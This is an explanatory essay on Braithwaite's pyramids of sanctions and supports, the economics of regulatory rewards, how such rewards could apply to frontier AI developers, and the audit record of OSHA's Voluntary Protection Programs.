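# Rewarding AI developers for exceeding safety requirements: the pyramid of supports and its record

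## What the pyramid of supports is

Responsive regulation is a theory of how government agencies can get companies to obey the law. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set it out in 1992. An agency starts with persuasion, turns to harsher measures if a company resists, and eases off once the company complies. These steps, from mildest to harshest, make up the pyramid of sanctions. In 2007 Braithwaite and two co-authors added a second series of steps, the pyramid of supports, which offers praise, prizes and help to organizations that do well. Some laws and proposals for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also include rewards for good performance.

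### Why persuasion comes first

Regulators, and the scholars who study them, have long disagreed about how to get businesses to comply. Some think managers care only about the bottom line, so an agency must punish every breach, while others think most managers are responsible people whom an inspector can persuade. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite (2008) finds a good deal of truth in both views and concludes that an agency should neither always punish nor always persuade. Cynical firms exploit an agency that never punishes, but punishment can destroy goodwill and reduce compliance. Since the agency rarely knows in advance which kind of firm it faces, it tries the cheaper and more respectful measure first, then chooses its next step based on how the firm responds.

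The standard example from 1992 has six rungs: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's license, and revocation. The regulator should normally start by talking, however serious the violation, even when a nuclear plant has flouted its safety obligations. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, a 2015 survey by Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite, gives an exception: when toxic waste is running into a waterway, the regulator has to stop the discharge at once.

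Each level of the pyramid assumes a different reason why a firm breaks the rules. Dialogue at the base suits a firm that wants to do right, and penalties in the middle suit a firm that weighs the cost of complying against the gain from cheating. Incapacitation, at the top, takes away the firm's ability to do harm. It comes last because it is the most drastic measure and because no penalty can correct some failures. A fine does not give a plant manager the engineering knowledge needed to comply, and for some offenses no fine makes compliance the more profitable choice.

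Most dealings should still stay at the base of the pyramid, because firms can see the penalties above it. A firm that expects the agency to keep escalating will find it cheaper to settle early by fixing the fault, compensating the victims and paying for a better compliance system. The firm in effect punishes itself, and the agency saves its few prosecutors for firms that hold out. The pyramid needs several levels to make the threat believable. If an agency's only sanction is to close a business, firms know it can hardly use that sanction against an ordinary offense.

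People also comply more readily with rules that they think are fair. An inspector may let a first offense pass and explain that she will have to refer a second one to the prosecutors. If the manager accepts this, he will probably regard a later prosecution as fair. But if she dwells on the threat, he will start thinking about protecting himself, so Braithwaite wants punishment to stay in the background, known to everyone but seldom mentioned. He cites a 1996 study in which Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson examined business students' intentions to commit four types of corporate crime. Where the students held personal moral codes, those codes predicted their answers better than the threat of sanctions did, though the threat mattered too. The study measured students' stated intentions, which may differ from how a board decides whether to spend money.

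### Expanding strengths

The second ladder grew partly out of a weakness in the first. Escalation works only if the regulator meets the same firm repeatedly. In the chemicals industry, for example, an agency can do this with a handful of multinationals but not with hundreds of small firms. Many of these small firms are barely viable, and they often need the most help. One of Braithwaite's answers was to oblige large companies to build up the abilities of the small firms they trade with. He then generalized the idea. Malcolm Sparrow, an American scholar of regulation, had advised regulators to "pick problems and fix them", and Braithwaite added that they should also "pick strengths and expand them", because strengths absorb weaknesses as they grow. For example, if work goes undone in an organization, a manager can dismiss or retrain the lazy employees, or bring in more of the energetic people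 who take on neglected jobs when they notice them.

*Regulating Aged Care*, the 2007 book by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, set the two pyramids side by side for nursing homes.

| Rung | Pyramid of sanctions | Pyramid of supports |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "Capital punishment" (loss of the license) | "Academy award" |
| Fourth | Escalated sanctions | Larger prizes or grants for building strengths |
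| Third | Sanctions to deter | A prize or grant for building strengths |
| Second | Shame for inaction | Informal praise for progress |
| Base | Education and persuasion about a problem | Education and persuasion about a strength |

Both ladders begin with conversation, but on different subjects, and the support ladder gives an inspector something useful to do when she lacks the evidence for a sanction. Braithwaite imagines an inspector in a nursing-home dining room who suspects that one resident, Mr. Smith, is not getting enough help with his food. She cannot prove neglect, and an inspector who thinks only of enforcement would let the matter drop. One who also thinks of support praises the help she saw staff give to Mrs. Jones, then asks them who else might benefit from it. They may name Mr. Smith, or they may explain why he needs no help, in which case she learns that she was wrong.

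There is some data on the second rung. In a 1993 study of 410 Australian nursing homes, Makkai and Braithwaite found that inspectors who used more praise obtained higher compliance two years after their inspection. This association does not show how much of the improvement the praise itself produced. The upper rungs hold money and public honors. Ivec and Braithwaite place existing award schemes there, including the Better Practice Awards of Australia's aged-care quality agency and the annual awards of Safe Work Australia, the national workplace safety body.

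Sanctions and supports also call for different timing. A regulator should respond to a problem promptly, before it grows, but should wait patiently for strengths to emerge from the firms themselves. Braithwaite describes sanctions as keeping performance above a floor and supports as taking it through a ceiling. The leading firms raise their own standards beyond what the law requires, and the regulator then uses their example to get the laggards to improve.

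His best example is American nursing homes. In the late 1980s, their staff regularly tied up 42 percent of residents, usually under a doctor's signed order that inspectors felt unable to question. The National Citizens' Coalition for Nursing Home Reform then ran a campaign in Washington called Untie the Elderly. It celebrated homes that managed without restraints and introduced their nurses to people who thought such care impossible. During the 1990s, inspectors elsewhere began to reject a signed order unless the staff had first looked for an alternative. By 2006, fewer than 4 percent of residents were in restraints. The leaders' practice had become the standard for everyone else, as the theory predicts. But the praise came more from a campaigning group than from the regulator, and inspections became stricter in the same years, so the decline is better evidence for using both pyramids than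 for using praise alone.

### Other versions of the ladder

Braithwaite and others later drew similar pairs for medicines and for the licensing of health-care providers. The content of the rungs changes with the field. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Janet Hope, Dianne Nicol and Braithwaite work out a support ladder for biotechnology, including drug development, where they want companies to share patented knowledge more widely:

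- At the base, researchers document the ways in which companies can share patents and still earn money, and publish what they find.
- On the second rung, scientists and firms discuss concrete proposals. One was the Tropical Diseases Initiative of 2004, a plan to develop drugs through the kind of open collaboration that produces free software.
- The third rung is for trials of promising schemes, for which foundations and government agencies have paid some of the staff.
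- On the fourth, those running the ladder protect the schemes that succeed and create incentives for others to adopt them.
- At the top they give public recognition to those who use their patents to foster collaboration.

As in the pyramid of sanctions, the steps run from the cheapest and least intrusive to the most demanding. Most of them provide information and practical help, and formal recognition comes only at the end. A program that gives rewards without that help has therefore adopted only part of the idea.

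South Australia's environment agency simplified the scheme by using a single continuum instead of two ladders. The continuum runs from the full force of the law to recognition and reward. Ivec and Braithwaite call the agency a notable example of regulation through support, and they see considerable room for more of it in Australia. However, their survey draws on agencies' own websites and public documents, and they did not try to judge whether the schemes worked.

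### Two pyramids for one firm

A regulator can escalate both sanctions and supports for the same organization at the same time. Ivec and Braithwaite describe a firm that breaks one rule, because it lacks the skill to comply or will not spend the money, but goes well beyond the law elsewhere in its work. The regulator sanctions the breach, with increasing pressure, and publicly recognizes the excellent work. It can then address the breach without giving the firm reason to feel that the regulator has given up on it.

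Australian nursing-home law links the ladders of sanctions and supports even more closely, since it requires homes to improve continuously on a range of standards. Even a home that already performs well must prove that it has done better than last year. Criminal penalties would be inappropriate for failing to prove improvement, so Braithwaite recommends financial penalties on the sanctions ladder and prizes and reputational rewards on the supports ladder. He also warns of homes that make a show of improving for inspectors.

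Braithwaite's confidence in rewards grew over time. In *Rewards and Regulation*, published five years before the second pyramid appeared, Braithwaite (2002) rated punishment as the more useful tool in regulation. In *The Essence of Responsive Regulation*, a lecture he published as an essay the following year, Braithwaite (2010) put both pyramids at the center of the theory and argued that regulators can do most of their work on the pyramid of supports because they can escalate on the pyramid of sanctions. The 2011 essay reduced the theory to nine principles. One is to praise commitment and help leaders pull laggards "up through new ceilings of excellence"; another is to signal a range of sanctions without threatening to use them. Kolieb (2015), in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, later proposed a "regulatory diamond" to strengthen the model.

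### Four kinds of reward

A regulatory reward is any benefit that a regulator or a law gives for good performance. Four kinds matter most for companies:

- Praise covers everything from an inspector's kind word to a published rating or a national award. Its value to a firm lies in its reputation with customers, staff and investors.
- Reduced scrutiny means fewer inspections, audits or demands for information, and it saves the firm staff time and disruption. Some of the agencies in Ivec and Braithwaite's survey already gave it tacitly, by leaving well-behaved firms alone.
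- A safe harbor protects a firm from some or all legal liability if it meets stated conditions. It is worth as much as the lawsuits and penalties it prevents, and so most to a firm whose product could do great damage.
- Faster approval lets a firm sell its product sooner. The gain can be large where rivals are close behind, but it exists only where the law makes firms wait for permission.

The nursing-home ladder contains only the first of these, along with prizes and grants. The other three have a drawback that praise does not, because each loosens part of ordinary regulation. An agency that inspects a firm less often will detect fewer of its breaches, and a firm with a safe harbor faces less legal liability if it causes harm.

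### What a frontier developer can exceed

In late 2026, the requirements that frontier developers could be rewarded for exceeding come mainly from three laws. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework describing how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry best practice, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which also centers on published safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires more.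 Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

The American part of this floor consists largely of disclosure and sets no maximum level of risk for a model. A company can therefore exceed it by disclosing more, for instance in a fuller framework, without making any model safer. A developer could go beyond the floor in substance by giving independent evaluators access to a model before release and letting them publish whatever they find. It could also hold back a finished model, or its most dangerous capabilities, when the law would allow a release, or report near misses too minor to count as critical incidents. Braithwaite notes that airlines are said to reward pilots and other staff for reporting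 near misses, and he links this habit of learning to the decline in deaths from air travel. Rewarding AI developers for such reports would need some care, because a company that reports many near misses will look less safe than a rival that reports none.

The regulator also has to find out whether the conduct took place. In one American study that Braithwaite cites, according to nursing-home records, staff turned 95 percent of the residents at risk of pressure sores every two hours, but researchers who observed the residents found that 78 percent were not moved even every three hours. An AI developer's published safety framework is also written by the company about itself, so a regulator that grants rewards based on it needs someone to check what the engineers actually do.

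## When rewards should work, in theory

In his 2002 article *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite argued that regulators should prefer punishment to reward. He accepted that rewards work well in markets but argued that they work less well when regulators use them, and he thought money rewards were appropriate only under narrow conditions.

### Why a regulator is not a market

Most markets are contestable, meaning that a new firm can enter and take customers from one that performs badly. A firm in such a market usually does best by improving its product, and Braithwaite calls this a competitor mentality. Regulatory power is mostly not contestable. A factory, for example, cannot switch to another environment agency. When a single agency decides who gets a reward, a firm can earn it by performing well, but it can also lobby over how the agency defines good performance or arrange its records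 to suit the definition. Braithwaite calls lobbying or arranging records this way a fixer or game-playing mentality.

He adds that firms are likely to resist control through a regulator's rewards more than they resist market discipline. A manager who accepts falling sales as a fact of business may resent an official who offers her a bonus for good behavior.

Both points compare regulators with markets, so they do not yet show that punishment works better than reward. A firm can lobby an agency about fines too. Braithwaite argues that if the pyramid of sanctions is a good way to get firms to comply, then punishment is more useful than reward, and a reward in the middle of the pyramid creates moral hazard. Moral hazard is the temptation to behave worse because someone else will bear the consequences. A firm normally reaches the middle of the pyramid by refusing to comply when the agency asked.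 Suppose one factory repairs a leak at the inspector's request, while its neighbor refuses until the agency offers it $50,000. The agency has rewarded the refusal, so next time both factories will wait for an offer.

Rewards can do less harm at the base of the pyramid, because no firm has refused yet. Braithwaite still sets three conditions for them to work. The performance must be transparent and easy to measure. The firm must be weak compared with the regulator. It must also lack "weapons of the weak", quiet methods such as delay and feigned ignorance that people with little power use to frustrate those above them.

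Where these conditions hold, regulation can gain some of the efficiency of a market. For example, if a meter records the sulfur from every chimney, an agency can let power plants trade their obligations. A plant that can remove a ton for $100 does so and sells the credit to a plant that would have had to spend $300. Without reliable meters, a plant could sell credits for sulfur it hadn't removed.

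Braithwaite makes an exception for informal rewards such as praise and letters of recognition, which he considers "rather consistently useful" in securing compliance. A letter has no cash value, so a firm has little reason to scheme to get one. It would have more reason if the letter became a public rating that customers and investors act on.

### The conditions applied to frontier AI

A regulator can easily check whether a frontier developer published its safety framework on time, or whether it gave outside evaluators a month with a new model. But the regulator's main goal is to lower the chance of rare and severe harm, which is much harder to observe. Suppose one developer runs a 2 percent risk of a serious accident each year and another has cut its risk to 1 percent. The first has about a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without an accident, and the second about 95 percent.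 Their records will probably look the same, although the first runs twice the risk. The regulator will therefore be tempted to reward documents and procedures rather than lower risk.

Frontier developers are not weak either. They know their own models better than any agency does, and they can afford large teams of engineers and lawyers. A government that wants their investment or uses their products also has reason to avoid conflict with them. Braithwaite's condition fits a small start-up better, but California's SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers.

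A large company can also use the weapons of the weak, because it chooses many of the tests run on a model before release and decides how to word the results. An agency that sees only the written report cannot tell what the company left out. The market offers little reassurance either. Braithwaite excludes oligopolies, markets with a few dominant sellers, from his claim that firms do best to compete, and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

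A weak regulator can gain power by enlisting others. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite describes British nursing-home inspectorates that had few legal powers and little money but still greatly improved care. They published damning inspection reports online, and banks became reluctant to lend to the homes. He takes the idea of escalating through partners from Peter Drahos, another scholar of regulation. For AI, insurers or large customers could take the place of the banks. This would reduce the imbalance of power but not solve the problem of measurement. The banks could rely on inspectors' reports, and an insurer would need equally independent information about what happens inside an AI company.

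### How far the pyramid of supports answers the objections

The later design deals with moral hazard by putting rewards on a separate pyramid. A firm moves up the pyramid of supports by doing well, and if it resists the regulator, it moves up only the pyramid of sanctions. When Braithwaite says that a regulator must reward reform on the pyramid of sanctions, he means that it should ease off once the firm complies. The firm is then in the same position as one that complied all along, so it has gained nothing by resisting.

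The lower rungs of the new ladder also include the informal praise he had approved of in 2002, and he later added a general preference for "governing by providing". In Timor-Leste in 2006, for example, village chiefs told New Zealand police about conflict over a water pump, and the police agreed to get an aid organization to give the village priority for a new one. The pump removed a cause of the fighting rather than rewarding good behavior, so nobody had to measure how peaceful the village had been before providing it.

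Braithwaite does not believe that more punishment always brings more compliance. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, he says that the frequency of criminal prosecutions appears to be a weak predictor of compliance. He thinks prosecutions make a critical contribution when they lead to more discussion, lower down the pyramid, between regulators and firms.

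Measurement and power are still problems at the upper levels of the pyramid. An agency that gives out prizes and grants still has to distinguish real strengths from the appearance of them, and powerful firms can still press for a definition of strength that suits them. Giving an award to the wrong nursing home does fairly little harm, but giving legal protection to the wrong company would do much more if its product could cause a catastrophe.

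Kolieb's regulatory diamond combines compliance regulation, which gets firms to meet the legal standard, with aspirational regulation, which encourages them to go beyond it. He gives law a "limited but vital role" in this model. Rewards belong with aspirational regulation, because a regulator that pays firms to do what the law already requires spends money on something it could get by enforcement.

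Rewarding companies for exceeding the legal minimum creates a difficulty where that minimum is low, as it is for frontier AI in the United States. A government may offer rewards for basic precautions that it could require, and companies that collect the rewards will have reason to oppose a stricter law. If the government does raise the minimum to match the leaders, as Braithwaite's theory recommends, the leaders lose their reward for that conduct. Some may then hold back their next improvement. Others may welcome the change, because their rivals will have to bear the same costs.

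### The cost of keeping a promise

*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) begins by showing that rewards and threats can have the same effect on behavior. If a task costs someone $99 of effort, a promise of $100 and a threat to take away $100 will both persuade them to do it. But someone has to pay the reward every time it works, while a threat that works costs the regulator little because it never has to be carried out.

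The equivalence holds even when the regulator checks only some firms and makes mistakes. In both cases, the reward or fine must equal

effort cost ÷ [p × (1 − a − b)],

where p is the chance of a check, a is the chance that the regulator takes a complying firm for a violator, and b is the chance of the opposite mistake. Suppose the effort costs 20, the regulator checks half of the firms, and each kind of mistake happens 10 percent of the time. The reward or fine must then be 50, two and a half times the cost of the effort. Poor measurement makes both methods more demanding.

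Rewards and fines differ in how often the regulator has to apply them. If it checks 100 firms without error and 90 comply, it must pay 90 rewards or collect 10 fines. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that when a reward and a fine cost the same to apply, rewards are cheaper only if fewer than half of the firms comply. By this reasoning, a regulator that expects most companies to comply should rely on the threat of fines.

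There are so few frontier developers that cash prizes for all of them would hardly strain a national budget. The larger rewards on offer need no cash, and reduced scrutiny even saves the agency money. But other people may be harmed by a fault that an inspection would have caught, or may be unable to sue a company with a safe harbor. These losses are easy to overlook because no agency pays for them.

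In *Reversible Rewards*, Ben-Shahar and Bradford propose that the enforcer set up a fund and offer it to a party in return for not breaking the rule. If the party refuses, the enforcer can spend the fund only on punishing it. Suppose the fund holds $50 and each dollar spent on punishment costs the violator a dollar. A party that accepts gains $50 and one that refuses loses $50, so the $50 fund creates a $100 incentive. However, the scheme pays people for giving up a violation, which brings back the moral hazard that worried Braithwaite.

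There is also a strong argument for rewards when the regulator does not know each firm's costs. Suppose a precaution is worth $100 to society and costs one firm $90 and another $110, but the regulator cannot tell which is which. A $100 fine gets the first firm to take the precaution, but it punishes the second for skipping a precaution that would have cost more than it was worth. A $100 reward gets the same precaution from the first firm and punishes nobody. For the same reason, governments reward inventors with patents instead of fining everyone who fails to invent something.

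Legal systems have traditionally relied more on punishments than on rewards, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013). In a later chapter, they suggest that rewards have become more common because it is harder to know what to expect of each person in a more complex society. Much AI safety work presents the same difficulty. A regulator cannot sensibly order a company to invent a better test for dangerous behavior by a set date, but it could reward a company that invents one.

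Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest seem to disagree with Braithwaite about measurement. He wants rewards only where performance is easy to measure. They calculate that when everyone complies, worse information makes rewards more attractive compared with fines, because mistaken fines fall on the innocent. But in their model, the regulator makes mistakes at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, whereas Braithwaite expects firms to cause mistakes by playing games with the regulator.

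### When imitation pays

Suppose a reward is worth 15 to an AI developer. Real safety work costs 20 and brings the company 8 in private benefit, perhaps because its products fail less often. The company would lose 12 by doing the work without the reward, but would gain 15 + 8 − 20 = 3 with it.

The company could also imitate the work, for example by writing an impressive report about tests that it ran carelessly. This costs 3, so it leaves a gain of 12 if nobody finds out. Let q be the probability that the regulator exposes the imitation. The company then forfeits the reward and pays a penalty, L. On average, imitation brings

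12 − q(15 + L).

Real work pays better than imitation only if q(15 + L) is greater than 9, where q is the share of imitations the regulator exposes and L is the penalty for an exposed imitation. If an exposed company loses only the reward, the regulator has to expose more than 60 percent of imitations. With a penalty of 30, exposing more than 20 percent is enough.

A larger reward also helps because the imitator has more to lose. Doubling it to 30 would halve the required exposure rate, from 60 to 30 percent. But adding a penalty of 15 to the original reward would have the same effect, and companies that did real work would not have to pay it.

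The example has so far assumed that the reward leaves q unchanged. Now suppose the reward is less scrutiny. With q at 0.3 and a penalty of 30, imitation loses 1.5 on average, so the company does the real work. The regulator then inspects it less often, and q falls to 0.15. Imitation now gains 12 − 0.15 × 45 = 5.25, while real work still gains 3. To make real work the better choice again, the regulator would need a penalty above 45, up from 15 before. A strict check on entry does not solve the problem, because a company can do the real work until it qualifies and then stop.

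Other rewards can also weaken the deterrent. A safe harbor may cancel the penalty if it protects even a company that misled the regulator. Faster approval is hard to take back once a company has sold its product, so an imitator may keep the benefit even after being exposed. Each case in the table starts from an exposure rate of 0.3 and a penalty of 30.

| Reward | Effect on the deterrent | Gain from imitation | Gain from real work |
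|---|---|---|---|
| Cash prize | None | −1.5 | 3 |
| Reduced scrutiny | Exposure rate falls to 0.15 | 5.25 | 3 |
| Safe harbor that covers deception | Penalty falls to 0 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Faster approval, already used | Company keeps the 15 | 3 | 3 |

Each weakness has a remedy. An agency can still carry out some surprise inspections of the best-performing companies, and a legislature can withdraw a safe harbor from any company that lied to obtain it. A company keeps the benefit of faster approval, so the penalty has to be large enough to offset it.

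Practical help has an advantage over all of these rewards. Suppose the regulator shares testing methods that cut the cost of real work from 20 to 14. Real work then gains 9, and the imitator gets nothing extra because it was not going to run the tests properly. Even with no penalty, real work pays better once the regulator exposes more than 20 percent of imitations. This supports Braithwaite's decision to put help at the bottom of the pyramid and prizes higher up.

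### Rewards for a good record

Heavier penalties can deter honest companies too. Suppose the regulator mistakes real work for imitation 10 percent of the time. With a penalty of 30, these mistakes reduce an honest company's average payoff by 4.5, from a gain of 3 to a loss of 1.5. If the regulator exposes 30 percent of imitations, imitation also loses 1.5, so the company does best to give up the reward and do neither the real work nor the imitation.

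*Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2024) models firms that can comply with a regulation, break it, or avoid it by staying out of the regulated activity. Criminal law, by contrast, applies to everyone. In the model, the regulator rewards firms with a strong record of compliance. Their earlier article, *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (2020), similarly extends the basic model of law enforcement to include firms that can opt out, mistakes in enforcement, and firms that differ in more than their cost of compliance.

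Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that when compliance earns rewards and firms can stay out, the largest possible fine may not be the best one. More frequent audits may even lower the cost of enforcement. Economists have often recommended the opposite, rare audits with very large fines, because a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 deters a firm about as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $100. The invented example shows one reason to raise the chance of detection instead of the penalty. Raising q by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, increases the imitator's expected loss from 13.5 to 18. Raising the penalty by a third, from 30 to 40, increases it only to 16.5, because a larger penalty doesn't make the imitator more likely to lose the reward.

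They also find that a regulator can do harm by trying to raise the compliance rate, even when deterrence is too weak overall. Suppose five of ten firms comply, and stricter enforcement then drives out four violators and one complying firm. The compliance rate rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the number of complying firms falls from five to four, and the public loses whatever the five departed firms produced.

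For a frontier developer, staying out could mean ignoring a voluntary reward program, keeping a model out of one country or giving up frontier training. The public may be safer if a developer that cannot control its models stays out, but not if the most careful one stays out because it fears a mistaken penalty. Rewards for a good record have a further problem in this industry, because a company earns its record with models it has already released, and its next model may have dangerous abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

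## Exemption from routine inspection: American workplaces and English schools

Rewarding a firm with less scrutiny makes it easier for the firm to let its standards slip unnoticed. Two large programs have used this reward. Since 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, has exempted approved worksites from routine inspection. Schools in England with the top grade from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, had a similar exemption from 2012 to 2020.

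### How a workplace qualifies

The American scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), has three levels. Star is for sites with exemplary safety systems, and Merit is for good sites that could reach Star within a few years. Demonstration is for sites whose systems differ from the usual model, such as temporary construction projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that more than 95 percent of the sites OSHA itself supervised in 2008 held Star status.

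A site must have run a safety management system for at least a year before it applies. It also needs injury and illness rates below its industry's average, no open enforcement case and no willful violation in the past three years. If the workers have a union, it must support the application. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) lists seven elements the safety system must have, including worker participation, hazard control, training and regular evaluation.

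The test on injury rates is easier to pass than it sounds. Since 2008, a site has been able to compare its rate with the industry average from any of the three most recent years. If the industry averaged 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 injuries per 100 workers in those years, a site with a rate of 3.8 would pass, even though it was above the latest average.

OSHA then sends a team of three to five people for about four days. They walk through the site, interview managers and workers, and check the injury rates against the site's own records. Some team members are volunteers from other VPP sites, whom OSHA trains and swears in as "Special Government Employees". The site has up to 90 days to correct any hazards the team finds, and the head of OSHA makes the final decision on admission.

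Applicants can spend years preparing. The Four Seasons hotel in Atlanta earned Star status in 2026 after a six-year effort that included 600 hours of training, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Four Seasons Atlanta Earns OSHA VPP Star Status* (2026). That is a lot of work for a company that wants only to appear safe. But the check at entry cannot show whether a site will keep up the work afterward.

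### What the exemption covers

VPP sites are exempt from programmed inspections, which OSHA plans in advance. They must still obey every safety rule, and OSHA will inspect after a death, a serious accident or a formal complaint from workers. It can also send inspectors if a site refuses to fix a hazard that an evaluation team has found.

Between inspections, OSHA relies on each site to send in a yearly evaluation of its own safety system, including its injury rates. OSHA also returns to re-evaluate a new Star site after 30 to 42 months, and then every five years.

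For many sites this means more contact with the agency. ISHN's *OSHA Assistant Secretary David Keeling Outlines Strategy for Enforcement Modernization* mentions an industry talking point that OSHA would need nearly two centuries to inspect every American workplace. That average understates the chance of inspection in dangerous industries, but OSHA may never inspect an ordinary workplace. A VPP site trades a small chance of a surprise visit, with possible fines, for a scheduled visit at which the agency usually responds to a hazard by setting a deadline for fixing it.

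According to *Voluntary Protection Programs Review* (Smith, Griffin and colleagues, 2011), the VPP companies that an internal OSHA team heard from all wanted to keep the exemption. They said it was often the "hook" that persuaded managers to spend money on safety. Several unions opposed exempting sites in industries where OSHA was running a special inspection campaign. The team sided with the companies because it thought inspectors would achieve more at sites that OSHA had not visited in the past three to five years.

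### How a site loses its status

OSHA normally acts only when a site's three-year average injury rate exceeds the industry benchmark, and then gives the site two years to bring the rate down. Smaller sites can leave out their worst year in four, which may delay action by another year. A site can therefore stay in the program for up to six years with above-average injury rates.

If a re-evaluation finds that part of the safety system has slipped, OSHA can put the site on conditional status. The site must repair the system within 90 days and then maintain it for a year. If a site no longer meets the requirements at all, OSHA must ask it to withdraw. If it refuses, the regional office can give notice of termination. The site then has 30 days to appeal to the head of the agency.

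Smith and colleagues found considerable confusion in OSHA's regional offices about how termination worked. The manual at the time required the head of OSHA to approve any referral from a VPP evaluation team before inspectors could act on it, a protection that ordinary workplaces did not have.

The team proposed suspending a site's status while OSHA investigated a death. The association of VPP participants objected that people would assume the company was guilty before anyone had proved it. A union official replied that OSHA should not treat a company where a worker had died as if nothing had happened. In May 2013 OSHA adopted a version of the proposal. OSHA now changes a site's status to "inactive" within 10 days when a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection.

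### What happened after deaths and violations

GAO looked at all 30 VPP sites where OSHA knew of a death between January 2003 and August 2008. Those sites had 32 deaths in total. The VPP files contained no record of what the program's staff had done in response, so the auditors read the separate inspection files and interviewed regional officials. OSHA had let 17 of the sites stay in the program until their next scheduled review. One of them had three fatal accidents in five years. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found 10 violations related to a death, seven of them serious.

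The thirty sites were a small share of the 2,174 in the program by the end of 2008, and GAO did not compare them with similar workplaces outside it, so the deaths do not show that VPP sites were more dangerous than others. But OSHA often left a site's rating unchanged after a death, even though a death is a strong sign that the rating might be wrong.

Four years later, auditors found much the same pattern. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) examined 79 sites, about 4 percent of participants, where OSHA had inspected after an accident, complaint or referral between October 2008 and September 2012 and found serious violations.

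| What happened to the site | GAO: 30 sites with deaths | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General: 79 sites with serious violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the program | 17 | 55 |
| Went on conditional status | 5 | 2 |
| Left or was about to leave | 5 | 22 |
| Still under investigation | 3 | – |

OSHA staff had made or planned a visit, or taken similarly direct action, at only 27 of the 79 sites. At 38 others they had read case files, telephoned the site or spoken to the officials who ran the inspection. The inspector general also criticized OSHA for not asking why its evaluations had missed the problems.

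A further 157 participants had injury rates above their industry's average for at least two years. Together with the 79, they make up 236 of 1,834 participants, or 13 percent, and most of them remained in the program. OSHA called the 13 percent figure misleading because injury rates fluctuate, especially at small sites, and a bad rate does not prove that a safety system has failed. At a site with 50 workers, one extra injury raises the annual rate by two per 100.

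OSHA's objection is reasonable for the 49 sites that had exceeded the average for only two years. It is weaker for the other 108, whose three-year averages were too high by the program's own standard. OSHA had put 75 of these on a plan to reduce their rates, and five had withdrawn. For the remaining 28, OSHA either had documented no action or admitted that it had not set up the required plan.

### The quality of the injury data

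Because inspectors visit so rarely, OSHA depends on the rates that sites report. GAO compared the rates reported by a random sample of 184 VPP sites with those OSHA's teams had found on their visits. The data needed for the comparison were missing for more than two-fifths of the sample. The two rates differed at 35 percent of the remaining sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7.

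The inspector general made a similar comparison for 63 sites and found that 38 of the rates in OSHA's national compilation differed by at least half from those in the on-site reports. Officials attributed some of the differences to timing. Neither audit shows that companies usually understated their injuries, and OSHA itself made some of the errors. But a regulator cannot use such data to decide which sites no longer need inspecting.

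Some workers told GAO that managers used the program's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. A company could do this without an explicit threat, for example by promising a pizza party if nobody reported an injury that month. Workers would hide injuries to avoid spoiling their coworkers' party. In 2011 OSHA told VPP sites to drop incentives that could discourage reporting. Most companies with such incentives dropped them, and OSHA expelled a very few that did not.

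OSHA also fell behind on re-evaluation visits. In 2012 its national data listed 200 participants, or 11 percent, as overdue. After corrections, 127 were still at least six months late. The delays were partly due to rapid growth. The number of sites had more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, while headquarters gave each region annual targets for new members. Regional officials therefore had more reason to admit sites than to remove them. OSHA could not say exactly how many participants it had, because it kept their records in 11 databases that did not match.

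### Does the program reduce injuries?

OSHA's main evidence that VPP works is that members have lower injury rates than their industries as a whole. Barab (2012), OSHA's deputy head, defended the program before Congress in *Statement of Jordan Barab*. He said total injury and illness rates at members' fixed sites outside construction were 45 percent below the industry average. He also described a steel plant in Decatur, Alabama, whose rate was 83 percent below average within several years of joining.

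These comparisons suffer from a selection effect. VPP admits sites because their injury rates are low, so the comparisons credit the program with results that its members had before they joined. Suppose ten plants have injury rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the program admits the four with the lowest. Before the program has done anything, its members will average 2.5, which is 55 percent below the average of 5.5 for all ten plants.

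A better study would follow sites before and after they joined and compare them with similar sites that did not. OSHA had paid the polling company Gallup for a 2005 evaluation. Only 34 percent of participants completed the questionnaire, and Gallup did not verify their answers. Two-thirds of its report dealt with mentoring and outreach. GAO judged the findings unreliable. OSHA officials said low injury rates were already the best measure of success, so they planned no further study.

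GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. OSHA had tightened its record-keeping, begun annual audits of regional files and reviewed how it measured the program. These steps did not include a comparison with similar workplaces outside VPP, so the effect of membership on injuries remained unknown.

The evidence for ordinary inspections is stronger. Barab cited a study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson of workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Over the next four years, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent compared with those at similar workplaces that had no inspection. Random selection rules out the selection effect that makes the VPP figures unreliable.

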